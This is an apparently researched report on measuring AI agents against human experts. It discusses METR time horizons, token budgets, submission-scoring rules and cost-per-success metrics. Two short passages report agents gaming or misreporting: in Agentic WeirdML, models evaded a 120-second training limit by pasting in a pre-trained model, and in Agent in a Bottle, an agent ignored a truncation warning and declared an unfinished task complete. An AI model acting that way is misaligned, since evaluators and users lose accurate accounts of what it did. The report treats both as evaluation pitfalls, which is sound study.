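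For an employer, the last row of the table matters more than the averages. An expert who can repair the draft saves most of 18 hours, but one who has to rebuild it saves nothing and loses the time spent inspecting it.

### Do newer models still fall behind?

RE-Bench and PaperBench appeared in 2024 and 2025, but the contest analysis found the same pattern with two models from 2026. RE-Bench has become much less informative. On its seven tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 reached a fixed pass mark in 62% of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 97%, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which uses METR's published records. These rates don't show whether a person with 32 hours would get further than Opus 4.6.

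The newest models still have weaknesses in practical work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. This result doesn't show how time affects quality, since a model that falls short after an hour could still fall short after a week. To find out whether people still overtake agents, researchers would need to give the newest models and a group of experts the same open-ended tasks for several days and record how the performance of each changes over time.

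### What METR's time horizon measures

METR's time horizon also expresses an agent's ability in hours, but these hours measure how long tasks take humans, not how long the agent runs. For the version it released in January 2026, METR used 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled people made timed attempts at most of them, typically about four per task. METR took the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than the ordinary mean is. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human timings for 29% of the tasks and used a value supplied by an expert instead.

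An agent then makes six runs at each task, within limits on tokens and time, and METR fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as the human time t increases:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The number β controls how steeply success falls. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) rearranges the curve to give the horizon at any success rate p:

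horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the formula gives an 80% horizon of 12 × ¼, or three hours, and a 99% horizon of about seven minutes. METR's data can't support the 99% figure. METR (2026) estimates in a separate note on the measure's limitations that a 99% horizon would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far less than 1% of them mislabelled or broken.

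That note describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. An agent with a two-hour horizon can still succeed or fail consistently on particular two-hour tasks. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

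An agent with a 12-hour time horizon doesn't necessarily match an expert on 12-hour tasks. METR leaves out failed human attempts when it calculates horizons, so the human success rate at that length doesn't affect the result. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes accounting for the human success rate by defining the horizon as the task length at which the agent's success curve crosses the human one. By that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

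The alternative would answer a better question, but METR's human data are too weak to support it. A later post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, reports a crossing point equivalent to about 845,000 years of work. But if well-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's participants on the longest tasks, the crossing point for Claude Opus 4.5 would be 35.9 minutes. The two curves are so close together that a modest change in one can greatly change where they cross.

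### Latest estimates and their critics

The first three estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and predate METR's March correction to its curve-fitting. The last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
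| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), followed in November. The update added tasks that METR expects to take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) puts the time horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months.

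The evidence is weakest for long tasks. Of the 228 tasks in the January version, 31 were estimated to take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Faisal reports that human times in the November version are also mostly estimates. METR concedes that if its estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low, it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

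FrontierFinance shows how wrong such estimates can be. Its designers expected one type of spreadsheet model to take 13 to 16 hours, but both timed examples took 35. They expected another type to take 10 to 12 hours, but the examples took 6.5 and 7.5. These errors partly cancel in an average over many tasks, but five or ten long tasks may be too few.

Witkin also objects to the measured times. METR recruited many of its participants through its staff's professional networks, and in the original study had only about three successful timings per task. It paid participants by the hour, with bonuses for success and for being fastest. Witkin argues that most of them still earned more by working slowly, the opposite of the incentive in ABC-Bench. The participants also lacked the background that an employee would have. On a set of problems from METR's own software, its maintainers were 5 to 18 times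 faster than the hired participants. METR accepts the point about background, and says its two-hour tasks are ones that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project.

Many errors in the human times would have little effect on the rate of growth, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the graph can't be saved. If every task takes people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) recalculated the figures while allowing for uncertain timings and failed human attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves changed much more. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3, and counting failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. Witkin replies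 that the errors may differ between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler leaves open one such possibility, that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

Equal proportional increases in the horizon may also represent unequal progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task is for AI and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are almost no harder than tasks that take them two minutes. Improving from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten.

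Horizons fall sharply outside tasks that a computer can score. METR has found them 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a screen and operating a computer. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared company data on real tasks with horizons extrapolated from general benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the real-world horizons were, in Faisal's summary, about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and the extrapolated ones were 33 and 41 times longer. These ratios don't measure an error in METR's results, because the extrapolated horizons are not METR measurements and the companies' tasks depend on context that METR's tasks avoid. They do suggest that an employer should not assume a horizon of several hours applies to its own work.

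The robustness of the growth rate is little help in comparing agents with experts, because that comparison depends on the human times themselves. A laboratory citing a 12-hour horizon as evidence that an agent can replace its staff should time its own engineers on some of the same tasks, including failed attempts.

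## Setting the agent's token budget

Agents in METR's time-horizon tests, like those in most evaluations, have a token limit. If an agent reaches the limit before it finishes, the evaluator usually records a failure, though the agent may have needed only a few more steps. To compare the agent fairly with people, the evaluator has to know how many failures the limit caused and how much a larger budget would raise the agent's score.

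### How runs end

Evaluators can limit tokens, clock time, money or turns (a turn is one call to the model and the action that follows). They can also cap the length of a single response. This cap can make scores misleading, as *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) discusses, because a model cut off before it gives its answer looks unable to solve the task.

Terminal-Bench, the test of command-line work, sets a time limit for each task. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks as Software* that more than half of the failed attempts on a repaired version of the benchmark had run out of time. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI scaffold to 68% in Claude Code. At the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own basic scaffold. When Buchanan and colleagues extended the limits up to 32-fold, most of that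 gap closed, and a 30-point gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank to five. Terminus-2 had scored lower mostly because it was slower. At the longest limits, few runs timed out except those of some small models, so lack of time does not explain most of the remaining failures.

The loss can be larger when the work requires trial and error. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents must write suitably difficult tasks for another model. An agent can learn how difficult a draft is only by running the other model on it, and then it has to adjust the draft. Kimi K3 scored 0.184 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180 minutes.

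A larger budget doesn't help an agent that stops early. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) reports that 77.4% of runs on FrontierSWE, a set of long programming tasks with a 20-hour cap, ended before the cap, typically about halfway. Agents tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not they had recently been improving. In an extreme case from *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), an agent with a budget of 5 million tokens opened a file containing millions of entries, but the display cut off after 49 with a warning. The agent ignored the warning, processed the 49 entries and declared the task complete with about 4.95 million tokens unspent.

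Evaluators can separate these cases by recording how each run ended. *DeployBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can get research software running, does this for 51 runs per model.

| Model | Successes | Failures after the agent chose to stop | Failures at a time or step limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26 | 12 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 | 5 | 22 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 14 | 15 | 22 |
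| Grok-4.20 | 6 | 28 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 4 | 42 | 5 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached a limit in 22 of its 27 failures, so its score could be much too low. GPT-5.4-Mini failed at a limit in five runs, and it would have only nine successes even if more time had made all five succeed. To raise its score much further, evaluators would have to get it to continue when it would otherwise stop. If they prompt an agent to keep working, they should give the same prompt to people who hand in their work early.

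### The AI Security Institute's study

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of how scores change with much larger token budgets. They ran six models, three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks. They also reanalysed AISI's earlier results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models, though no benchmark covered all 12.

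In the main experiment, each model made ten runs at each task. In five runs, it received oracle feedback on whether each submission was correct, and the run ended once it solved the task. In the other five, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. All the models used the same ReAct scaffold, which summarised the history when it became too long. An agent could make up to 999 submissions, but the run ended if another model judged that at least three in a row were equivalent.

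| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget, in tokens | Tested budget | Average gain, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
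| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The cybersecurity data came from 71 short hacking exercises, with a cap of 50 million tokens, and The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, with a cap of up to 100 million. All these runs had oracle feedback.

The FrontierMath gain is the least certain. With 12 tasks, a gain of 11.7 points means an average of 1.4 more problems solved. The problems are also public, so newer models may have seen some of them in training. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with oracle feedback and 8.3 without, so nearly half of the larger gain depended on feedback that required knowing the answers.

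The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading for a different reason. The 7.3 million tokens correspond to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours. The median limit is 15 minutes, so an ordinary evaluation stops much earlier on most tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later post on this research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. That fits the large effect of time limits that Buchanan and colleagues found.

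### Measuring the plateau

METR describes a common way to choose a budget: increase it until the score stops rising, then report the score there. To decide whether a curve has flattened, McFadyen and colleagues calculate how fast the score was still rising at the cap:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

Here y is the score in percentage points and g is the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose an agent solves 40% of tasks within 5 million tokens and 43% within 10 million. Then g is 3/log₁₀(2), or about 10, so another tenfold increase would add about 10 points if the trend continued. McFadyen and colleagues treat growth as weak when g is below 1, which means the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

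By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. Increasing the budget by 37% added only 1.3 points, but if each further 37% increase added as much, a tenfold increase would add about nine points. All ten models tested on the hacking exercises were also still improving at 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, every model's score had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while newer ones generally continued to improve.

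The threshold is very strict for samples of this size. With 100 tasks and five runs per task, if two of the 500 runs first succeed during the last doubling, g is 1.3 and the curve counts as still rising. On FrontierMath, a single late success among 60 runs gives a g of 5.5. Evaluators should calculate an uncertainty range for g by resampling tasks, and be cautious about calling a curve flat or rising when that range includes the threshold.

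A curve can also flatten because of the rules for ending runs. Without feedback, 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam and all runs on HealthBench ended because the model repeated its answer. Once every run has ended, a larger token budget cannot raise the score. The plateau on HealthBench shows that this scaffold had stopped making progress, but a scaffold that made the model look for errors might have kept improving.

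### Crediting any correct submission

Allowing more submissions raised scores on all five main benchmarks. The table shows the gain from the first submission to the best result later in the run.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback, in points | Gain with oracle feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
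| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |

Feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. Agents got 90% of the gain within three or four submissions on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, but needed 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam. On TerminalBench, they needed five with feedback and 14 without.

The gains without feedback overstate the agent's ability to correct itself, because McFadyen and colleagues count a run as a success if any submission is correct. Suppose the agent answers a mathematics problem with 12, then 15, then 20, and the correct answer is 15. The run counts as a success because the evaluator in effect picks out the correct answer, but neither the agent nor a user would know which one it was.

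First-submission scoring counts only the 12. It measures what a user gets by accepting the agent's first answer, and it removes all the gains in the table. Last-submission scoring counts only the 20, so the agent can benefit from revising but loses credit if it abandons a correct answer. In a secondary analysis, both rules lowered scores on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that found a correct solution kept it. A small pilot suggests that using a model as the selector could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

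A further problem with HealthBench is that a model grades the answers, and its grades are noisy. Compared with two stronger graders, its errors had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1. These errors don't cancel out when the evaluator keeps the best grade, though McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel because grades are too high about as often as they are too low. If the errors were independent, the best of three equally good answers would score about 0.2 too high on average. The errors cluster by question, which reduces the effect, but some of the 13 to 16 points gained on HealthBench may still be luck.

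Human experts usually hand in one final version, so scoring only the last submission is the closest match for an agent that can revise. If evaluators credit any correct submission by the agent, they should also credit any correct draft by the expert.

### Small budgets hide progress on long tasks

McFadyen and colleagues divide the improvement from one generation of models to the next into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two runs. Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs for those tasks, and reliability is the share of runs in which it solves them. They exclude one benchmark, The Last Ones, which is a single task. Newer models had greater reach on all six of the other benchmarks, better reliability on five and better efficiency on four.

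A small token budget hides part of newer models' advantage, because much of that advantage is on harder tasks that take many tokens. The AISI post reports that the compute an agent needs for a task rises with the time a skilled person would take, roughly as a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long would therefore need about five to ten times as many tokens, so a single cap for all tasks cuts off the longest ones first. The Last Ones, for example, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

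For the best models on the hacking exercises, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% time horizon from about two hours to 14. The trend in horizons from model to model was also about 60% steeper at the higher cap. This may not apply everywhere, since a larger token budget barely changed METR's results with Claude Code. Evaluators should check the effect of the cap on their own tasks before comparing an agent's horizon with human working times.

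### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator can use a token budget serially, on one long run, or in parallel, on several shorter runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run using the full budget with ten runs using a tenth each, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. Splitting the budget raised the score from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench, it added only three to six points, and only when the total budget was close to the cap. Tasks in these three benchmarks involve steps that build on earlier ones, so a short run may end before it produces anything useful.

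Splitting the budget helped newer models less. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. The large gains on the other two benchmarks are partly due to a rule that ended a run when the agent repeated itself, which often left much of a long run's budget unused.

Parallel attempts can also beat an agent at equal cost. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, gave models 216 programming problems from Codeforces and up to $2 per problem. They compared three ways to spend it:

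- Repeated single calls, in each of which the model wrote a complete program without tools.
- One long run in SWE-agent, a scaffold in which the model could write, run and debug code.
- Three separate SWE-agent runs with a third of the money each.

Repeated single calls solved the most problems at every spending level, for every model and in all three difficulty divisions. They also solved the most when Dong and Shigida counted model calls instead of dollars. The agents had the advantage of seeing the judge's verdict on each submission and trying again, but many still failed because they kept adjusting a slow algorithm instead of finding a better one.

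Dong and Shigida give a rule for choosing between methods. If one attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a budget C pays for C/c attempts. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^(C/c), which is smallest when

−ln(1 − p) / c

is largest. Suppose a single call costs $0.05 and succeeds 5% of the time, while an agent run costs $1 and succeeds 60% of the time. The calls score 1.03 and the agent 0.92. With $2, forty calls succeed at least once with a probability of 87%, and two agent runs with a probability of 84%. The single call wins although it fails 19 times out of 20.

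The rule assumes independent attempts and a free, reliable check of every answer. Codeforces provides the check, but an employer without one would have to find the correct program among the forty. Dong and Shigida also tested only one agent scaffold, on self-contained problems, with older models such as o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. Their result is good evidence that one long run can be a poor use of money, but it doesn't show that repeated calls generally outperform current agents.

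### Do agents get enough labour?

In the post *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, Joel Becker and a co-author at METR argue that evaluators often don't give agents "adequate" labour, meaning enough tokens for performance to plateau or, if cost matters, enough to spend as much as a human would cost. METR's staff expected agents' scores on RE-Bench to level off with more attempts, but the scores kept rising.

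They also cite *PostTrainBench* (2026), in which an agent has ten hours and one high-end processor to train a basic language model for a particular benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and some of OpenAI's Codex models stopped after two to four hours on average, although they were free to continue, so a larger allowance alone would not have helped. Longer runs tended to score higher, but this may be partly because better agents persist longer. The only human comparison is with versions of the basic models trained by their developers, who spent far more.

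Their other main example is WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. They estimate that each task would take a person hundreds of dollars' worth of time, while agents spend a few dollars at most. They predict that recent agents might solve nearly all the tasks if they could spend about as much as a person would. The cost for a person is uncertain. In a discussion under *Introducing the WeirdML Benchmark*, the benchmark's creator says that a task would take a person several hours and that no human baseline exists. A commenter guesses less than an hour with a coding assistant. The human times in *WeirdML Time Horizons* are estimates by language models.

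*Agentic WeirdML*, a later experiment, partly tested this prediction by running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as agents on 17 tasks. They scored close to the best results on the ordinary benchmark on most tasks and fell short on a few harder ones. This gives the prediction little support, though tasks with scores already near the maximum leave little room for improvement. The agents also used their extra freedom to get around the 120-second limit on training a model within a submitted program. They trained a model beforehand and pasted it into the submission, Opus on five tasks and GPT-5.5 on four. Evaluators who let agents do more work need to check what they submit.

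The main objection to unlimited budgets is that they show only that a result is possible. When answers are easy to check, retries can keep raising accuracy, as they did for the early program-writing system AlphaCode. Accuracy may then never plateau, which leaves "enough tokens to reach a plateau" undefined. A commenter on Becker's post says that returns to best-of-k are logarithmic at best. If each doubling of the budget adds two points, a thousandfold increase adds only about 20.

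Becker and a co-author are right that a low score on a few dollars' worth of tokens is weak evidence of an agent's limits. Their alternative definition, under which the agent stops when its spending reaches the human cost, is better for comparisons with experts. An evaluator who lets the agent continue past that point should also give the experts more time, since their scores may still be rising too.

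### Choosing the budget and reporting the curve

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, suggests looking for the cap with the lowest cost per success. Suppose an agent succeeds on 5% of runs with a $2 cap, 40% with a $10 cap and 50% with a $40 cap, and spends an average of $2, $8 and $24 per run. Each success then costs $40, $20 and $48 respectively. The $10 cap is best for a user who can retry cheaply, but it misses tasks that the agent can solve only with the $40 cap. About 8% of AISI's tasks were first solved with between 10 million and 50 million tokens, so a test of what an agent can do at all should use a higher cap than the one with the lowest cost per success.

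A practical procedure follows from these results:

1. Set the top of the range by the claim. For a comparison with experts, use the experts' cost, and for misuse, what an attacker could plausibly spend.
2. Run a pilot on separate tasks with a generous cap, and give longer tasks more tokens. Record the tokens used at each submission and the reason each run ended.
3. Calculate g with its uncertainty. Double the cap until g is clearly small or the budget reaches the top of the range. If the score is still rising there, report it as a lower bound.
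4. Tell the agent its budget and scoring rule, and show it how much remains. Some agents in *Agent in a Bottle* lost many points through poor tracking of their tokens.
5. Repeat some tasks with smaller announced budgets, because an agent may work differently under a tighter limit.
6. Compare one long run with several shorter ones at the same total, using a selector that would exist in practice.
7. Fix the caps and rules, then run the test tasks, with several runs per task.

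A high token limit need not be prohibitively expensive. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each on average, so running 100 tasks five times each would cost about $5,000.

Few published evaluations give readers enough information to judge the budget. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources and found no token limit in 69% of them, no time limit in 77% and no number of submissions in 46%. Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, wants evaluators to replace single scores with curves of performance against compute. An invented example shows what a useful report would contain:

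| Token cap | First submission correct | Last submission correct | Any submission correct | Runs stopped by the cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 22% | 24% | 26% | 61% |
| 5 million | 31% | 35% | 40% | 30% |
| 10 million | 32% | 37% | 43% | 22% |

Suppose human experts, who each submit one final answer, score 38%. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the agent beats them if any correct submission counts, but scores only 37% if just its last submission counts. Its last-submission score rose by two points when the budget doubled from 5 million to 10 million tokens, so the agent would match the experts at about 14 million tokens if the trend continued.

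## Putting both sides on one scale of cost

Converting tokens and working hours into money is simple arithmetic, but the comparison depends on which costs the evaluator counts and how they combine cost with performance.

### What belongs in the bill

Both sides have the same kinds of cost, though some are easy to miss.

| Item | Agent | Expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work on the task | Tokens and tool fees | Wages and other employment costs |
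| Experiments | Processors, data and materials | Processors, data and materials |
| Failed work | Every run, including discarded ones | Dead ends and rejected drafts |
| Checking | A reviewer's time | A reviewer's time |
| Preparation | Building and tuning the scaffold | Learning the project |

Token charges are the easiest part of the agent's bill to find, but often not the largest. In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) count only tokens in their experiments, but say a practical calculation can also include tool fees, checks on each answer, losses from wrong answers and a share of fixed costs.

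Scaffold engineering is a fixed cost, so the amount it adds to each task depends on the number of tasks. If engineers spend 300 hours on a scaffold at $150 an hour, it costs $45,000. That adds $450 to each task in a benchmark of 100 tasks, but $4.50 to each task for an employer with 10,000 similar ones.

The cost of a human expert depends mostly on the hourly wage and the hours worked, and evaluators often have to guess both. For the AIME, a school mathematics contest, Erol and colleagues assumed 12 minutes per problem at an American tutor's rate of $45 to $100 an hour, or $9 to $20 per problem. At Indian tutors' rates, the same problem costs $2.84 to $4.55. For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they multiplied an expert's rate of $100 an hour by about 35 minutes and got $58. But 35 minutes is how long skilled people took on questions outside their own fields. An expert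 would probably take less time, and a non-expert would probably charge less, so $58 may be too high for either.

### The cost of one success

For tasks that end in success or failure, Erol and colleagues divide the expected cost of one attempt, C, by the probability that it succeeds, R:

cost-of-pass = C / R

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability R, one success takes 1/R attempts on average. For example, an agent that costs $4 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time would cost an average of $20 per success, while an expert who charges $150 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time would cost about $167.

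| | Agent | Expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost per success, without checking | $20 | $167 |
| Cost per success, with a $40 check on every answer | $220 | $211 |

Excluding the cost of checking answers, the agent costs about an eighth as much as the expert. If every answer needs a $40 check, the expert is slightly cheaper, because finding one good answer takes an average of five checks for the agent ($200) and 1.1 for the expert (about $44). The two cost the same when a check costs about $38.

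The formula also shows whether trying the agent before calling the expert saves money. If the expert's cost per success is V, one agent attempt with the expert as a fallback costs C + (1 − R)V. This is less than V only when C/R is less than V. With the $40 check, trying the agent first costs $213 on average, $2 more than going straight to the expert.

*Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025) gives real figures for 537 questions about public companies. On average, each question took an expert 16.8 minutes and cost $25.66. That cost excludes time spent reviewing answers, so the last column of the table adds an assumed $10 check, or about six and a half minutes of an expert's time. The expert's accuracy is 100% by definition, because the experts' own answers were the marking key.

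| | Cost per question | Accuracy | Cost per correct answer | With a $10 check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | $0.006 | 10.8% | $0.06 | $93 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | $1.02 | 45.9% | $2.22 | $24 |
| o3 | $3.79 | 46.8% | $8.09 | $29 |
| Expert | $25.66 | 100% | $25.66 | $36 |

A model that gets nine out of ten questions wrong is the cheapest of these without checking, but by far the most expensive when each check costs $10. At that price, the two stronger models still cost less than the expert, but o3 no longer does if a check costs more than about $15.

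Erol and colleagues demonstrated the same flaw by telling a model to answer multiple-choice questions at random. Its cost-of-pass on GPQA Diamond was about $0.0002, compared with $8.07 for the best genuine system, which had an expert for the questions it couldn't answer. They suggest excluding random guessers, charging for failures or requiring several successes in a row. Charging for checking would also work, and users really pay that cost.

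Dividing average cost by average accuracy gives only a rough estimate for a whole benchmark, because the model may never solve some questions, however often it tries. Erol and colleagues therefore calculate the cost-of-pass for each problem and use the expert's cost wherever it is lower. On the 2024 AIME, o3-mini cost about 2 cents per attempt and was right 77% of the time, which suggests about 3 cents per correct answer. The problem-by-problem calculation gives an average of $2.03. This would fit a case where o3-mini never solved three of the 30 problems and an expert solved them for $20 each. Nearly all of the $2.03 would then be human wages. With Indian wages, the figure falls to $0.49, with no change in the model's price or accuracy.

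The method assumes that an expert always succeeds and that the user knows in advance which problems to give to whom. The cost-of-pass is also an average, so it hides risk. With a 20% success rate, about one user in nine would still have no success after ten attempts, having spent $440 on attempts and checks.

### Review and rework in GDPval

Professional work often needs an hour or more of review, and somebody has to redo what fails. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) includes both costs. It is an OpenAI benchmark of office tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Professionals in the same occupation compared the models' work with an expert's without knowing which was which.

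For the 220 tasks in the cost analysis, experts took an average of 404 minutes per task, which came to $361 at the median wage for each occupation. The experts reported their own times, and other professionals checked the reports. Reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes, or $86. Patwardhan and colleagues then compared three ways of using a model.

The "naive" comparison divides the expert's cost by the model's and ignores quality. In the second method, an expert reviews one attempt by the model and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough. If w is the model's win rate, meaning how often graders rated its work better than the expert's, the average cost is

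model cost + review cost + (1 − w) × expert cost

In the third method, the expert keeps requesting and reviewing new attempts. With no limit on attempts, the average cost is (model cost + review cost) / w, which is a cost-of-pass that includes review. The table shows how many times cheaper each method is than an expert working alone.

| Model | Win rate | Naive | One try, then the expert | Repeated tries |
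| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-5's work cost about 76 cents per task, so the naive ratio of expert cost to model cost is 474. If an expert reviews one try and redoes the task when the output isn't good enough, review adds $86 and rework adds an average of $220. The total is $307, which is 15% less than the cost of the expert working alone. GPT-4o costs less than 10 cents per task, but using it makes the work more expensive because experts spend so much time reviewing output that they then have to replace. GPT-5's speed advantage also shrinks, from 90 times faster than an expert in the naive comparison to 1.12 times faster with one try.

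Some of the assumptions favor the expert. The expert redoes any model output that isn't better than an expert's own work, even if it is just as good. When other graders re-examined a sample of GPT-5's losses, they rated about 29% bad or catastrophic, most of the rest acceptable but weaker than the expert's work, and some better. An employer who accepted everything usable might keep roughly 80% of GPT-5's output, which would reduce the cost to about $160, less than half of the expert's $361. The review time may also be too high, since graders were comparing at least two pieces of work. The expert's own work is also assumed to need no review, though a supervisor would often check it.

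On the other side, the analysis omits the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Graders classed about 3% of GPT-5's losses as catastrophic, which is at most 2% of all its work. If reviewers missed one in ten of these mistakes, up to one task in 500 would end in a serious error. At that rate, an average loss of $27,000 per error would cancel the $54 saved per task. Such an error would cost far less in many offices, but it could cost more in medicine or law.

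### Why a cost comparison needs a date

The price of a given level of AI performance falls quickly, while wages change slowly. Erol and colleagues tracked the lowest cost of getting a correct answer from either a model or an expert between May 2024 and February 2025. They fitted a curve in which this cost declines towards a floor. The part above the floor halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of contest problems, and every 7.1 months on the AIME. At those rates, that part would fall about 25-fold in a year on MATH-500 and threefold on the AIME.

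In the earlier example, suppose the price of the agent's attempt falls from $4 to 40 cents and nothing else changes. With the $40 check, the cost per success falls from $220 to $202, so the agent is now cheaper than the expert, who costs $211. The agent's total cost falls by only 8% because checking makes up most of it. A cheaper agent helps most when checking is also cheap. Once the attempt costs far less than the check, only better accuracy or faster review can reduce the cost per success much further.

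METR cites research that finds that a fixed level of performance becomes much cheaper over time, but reaching the best available performance costs more and more. A report should therefore give the date, the model version, the prices and the number of tokens, so that readers can recalculate the result with current prices.

### Metrics for work with a score

Cost-of-pass works only when there is a clear line between success and failure. Much expert work instead has a score that can keep improving, such as the speed of a program. For this kind of work, METR's review uses the two score curves, s_A(x) for the agent and s_H(x) for humans. It also uses their inverses. For example, s_H⁻¹(s) is the amount people must spend to reach score s.

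| Metric | Formula | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-equivalent expenditure | s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) at a chosen x | What people would have to spend to match the agent |
| Expenditure horizon | sup{x : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)} | The highest budget at which the agent at least matches people |
| Maximum saving | max over x of s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x | The most money the agent can save compared with people |
| Relative cost at score s | s_H⁻¹(s) / s_A⁻¹(s) | How many times more people spend to reach s |

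To see how the metrics differ, suppose people can speed up a program by 1% for every $2,500 they spend, so s_H(x) = x/2,500. The agent makes quick gains at first and slower ones as spending rises, with s_A(x) = 0.02√x.

| Agent's spending | Speed-up | Human-equivalent expenditure | Saving | Relative cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | 0.2% | $500 | $400 | 5 |
| $625 | 0.5% | $1,250 | $625 | 2 |
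| $2,500 | 1% | $2,500 | $0 | 1 |
| $10,000 | 2% | $5,000 | −$5,000 | 0.5 |

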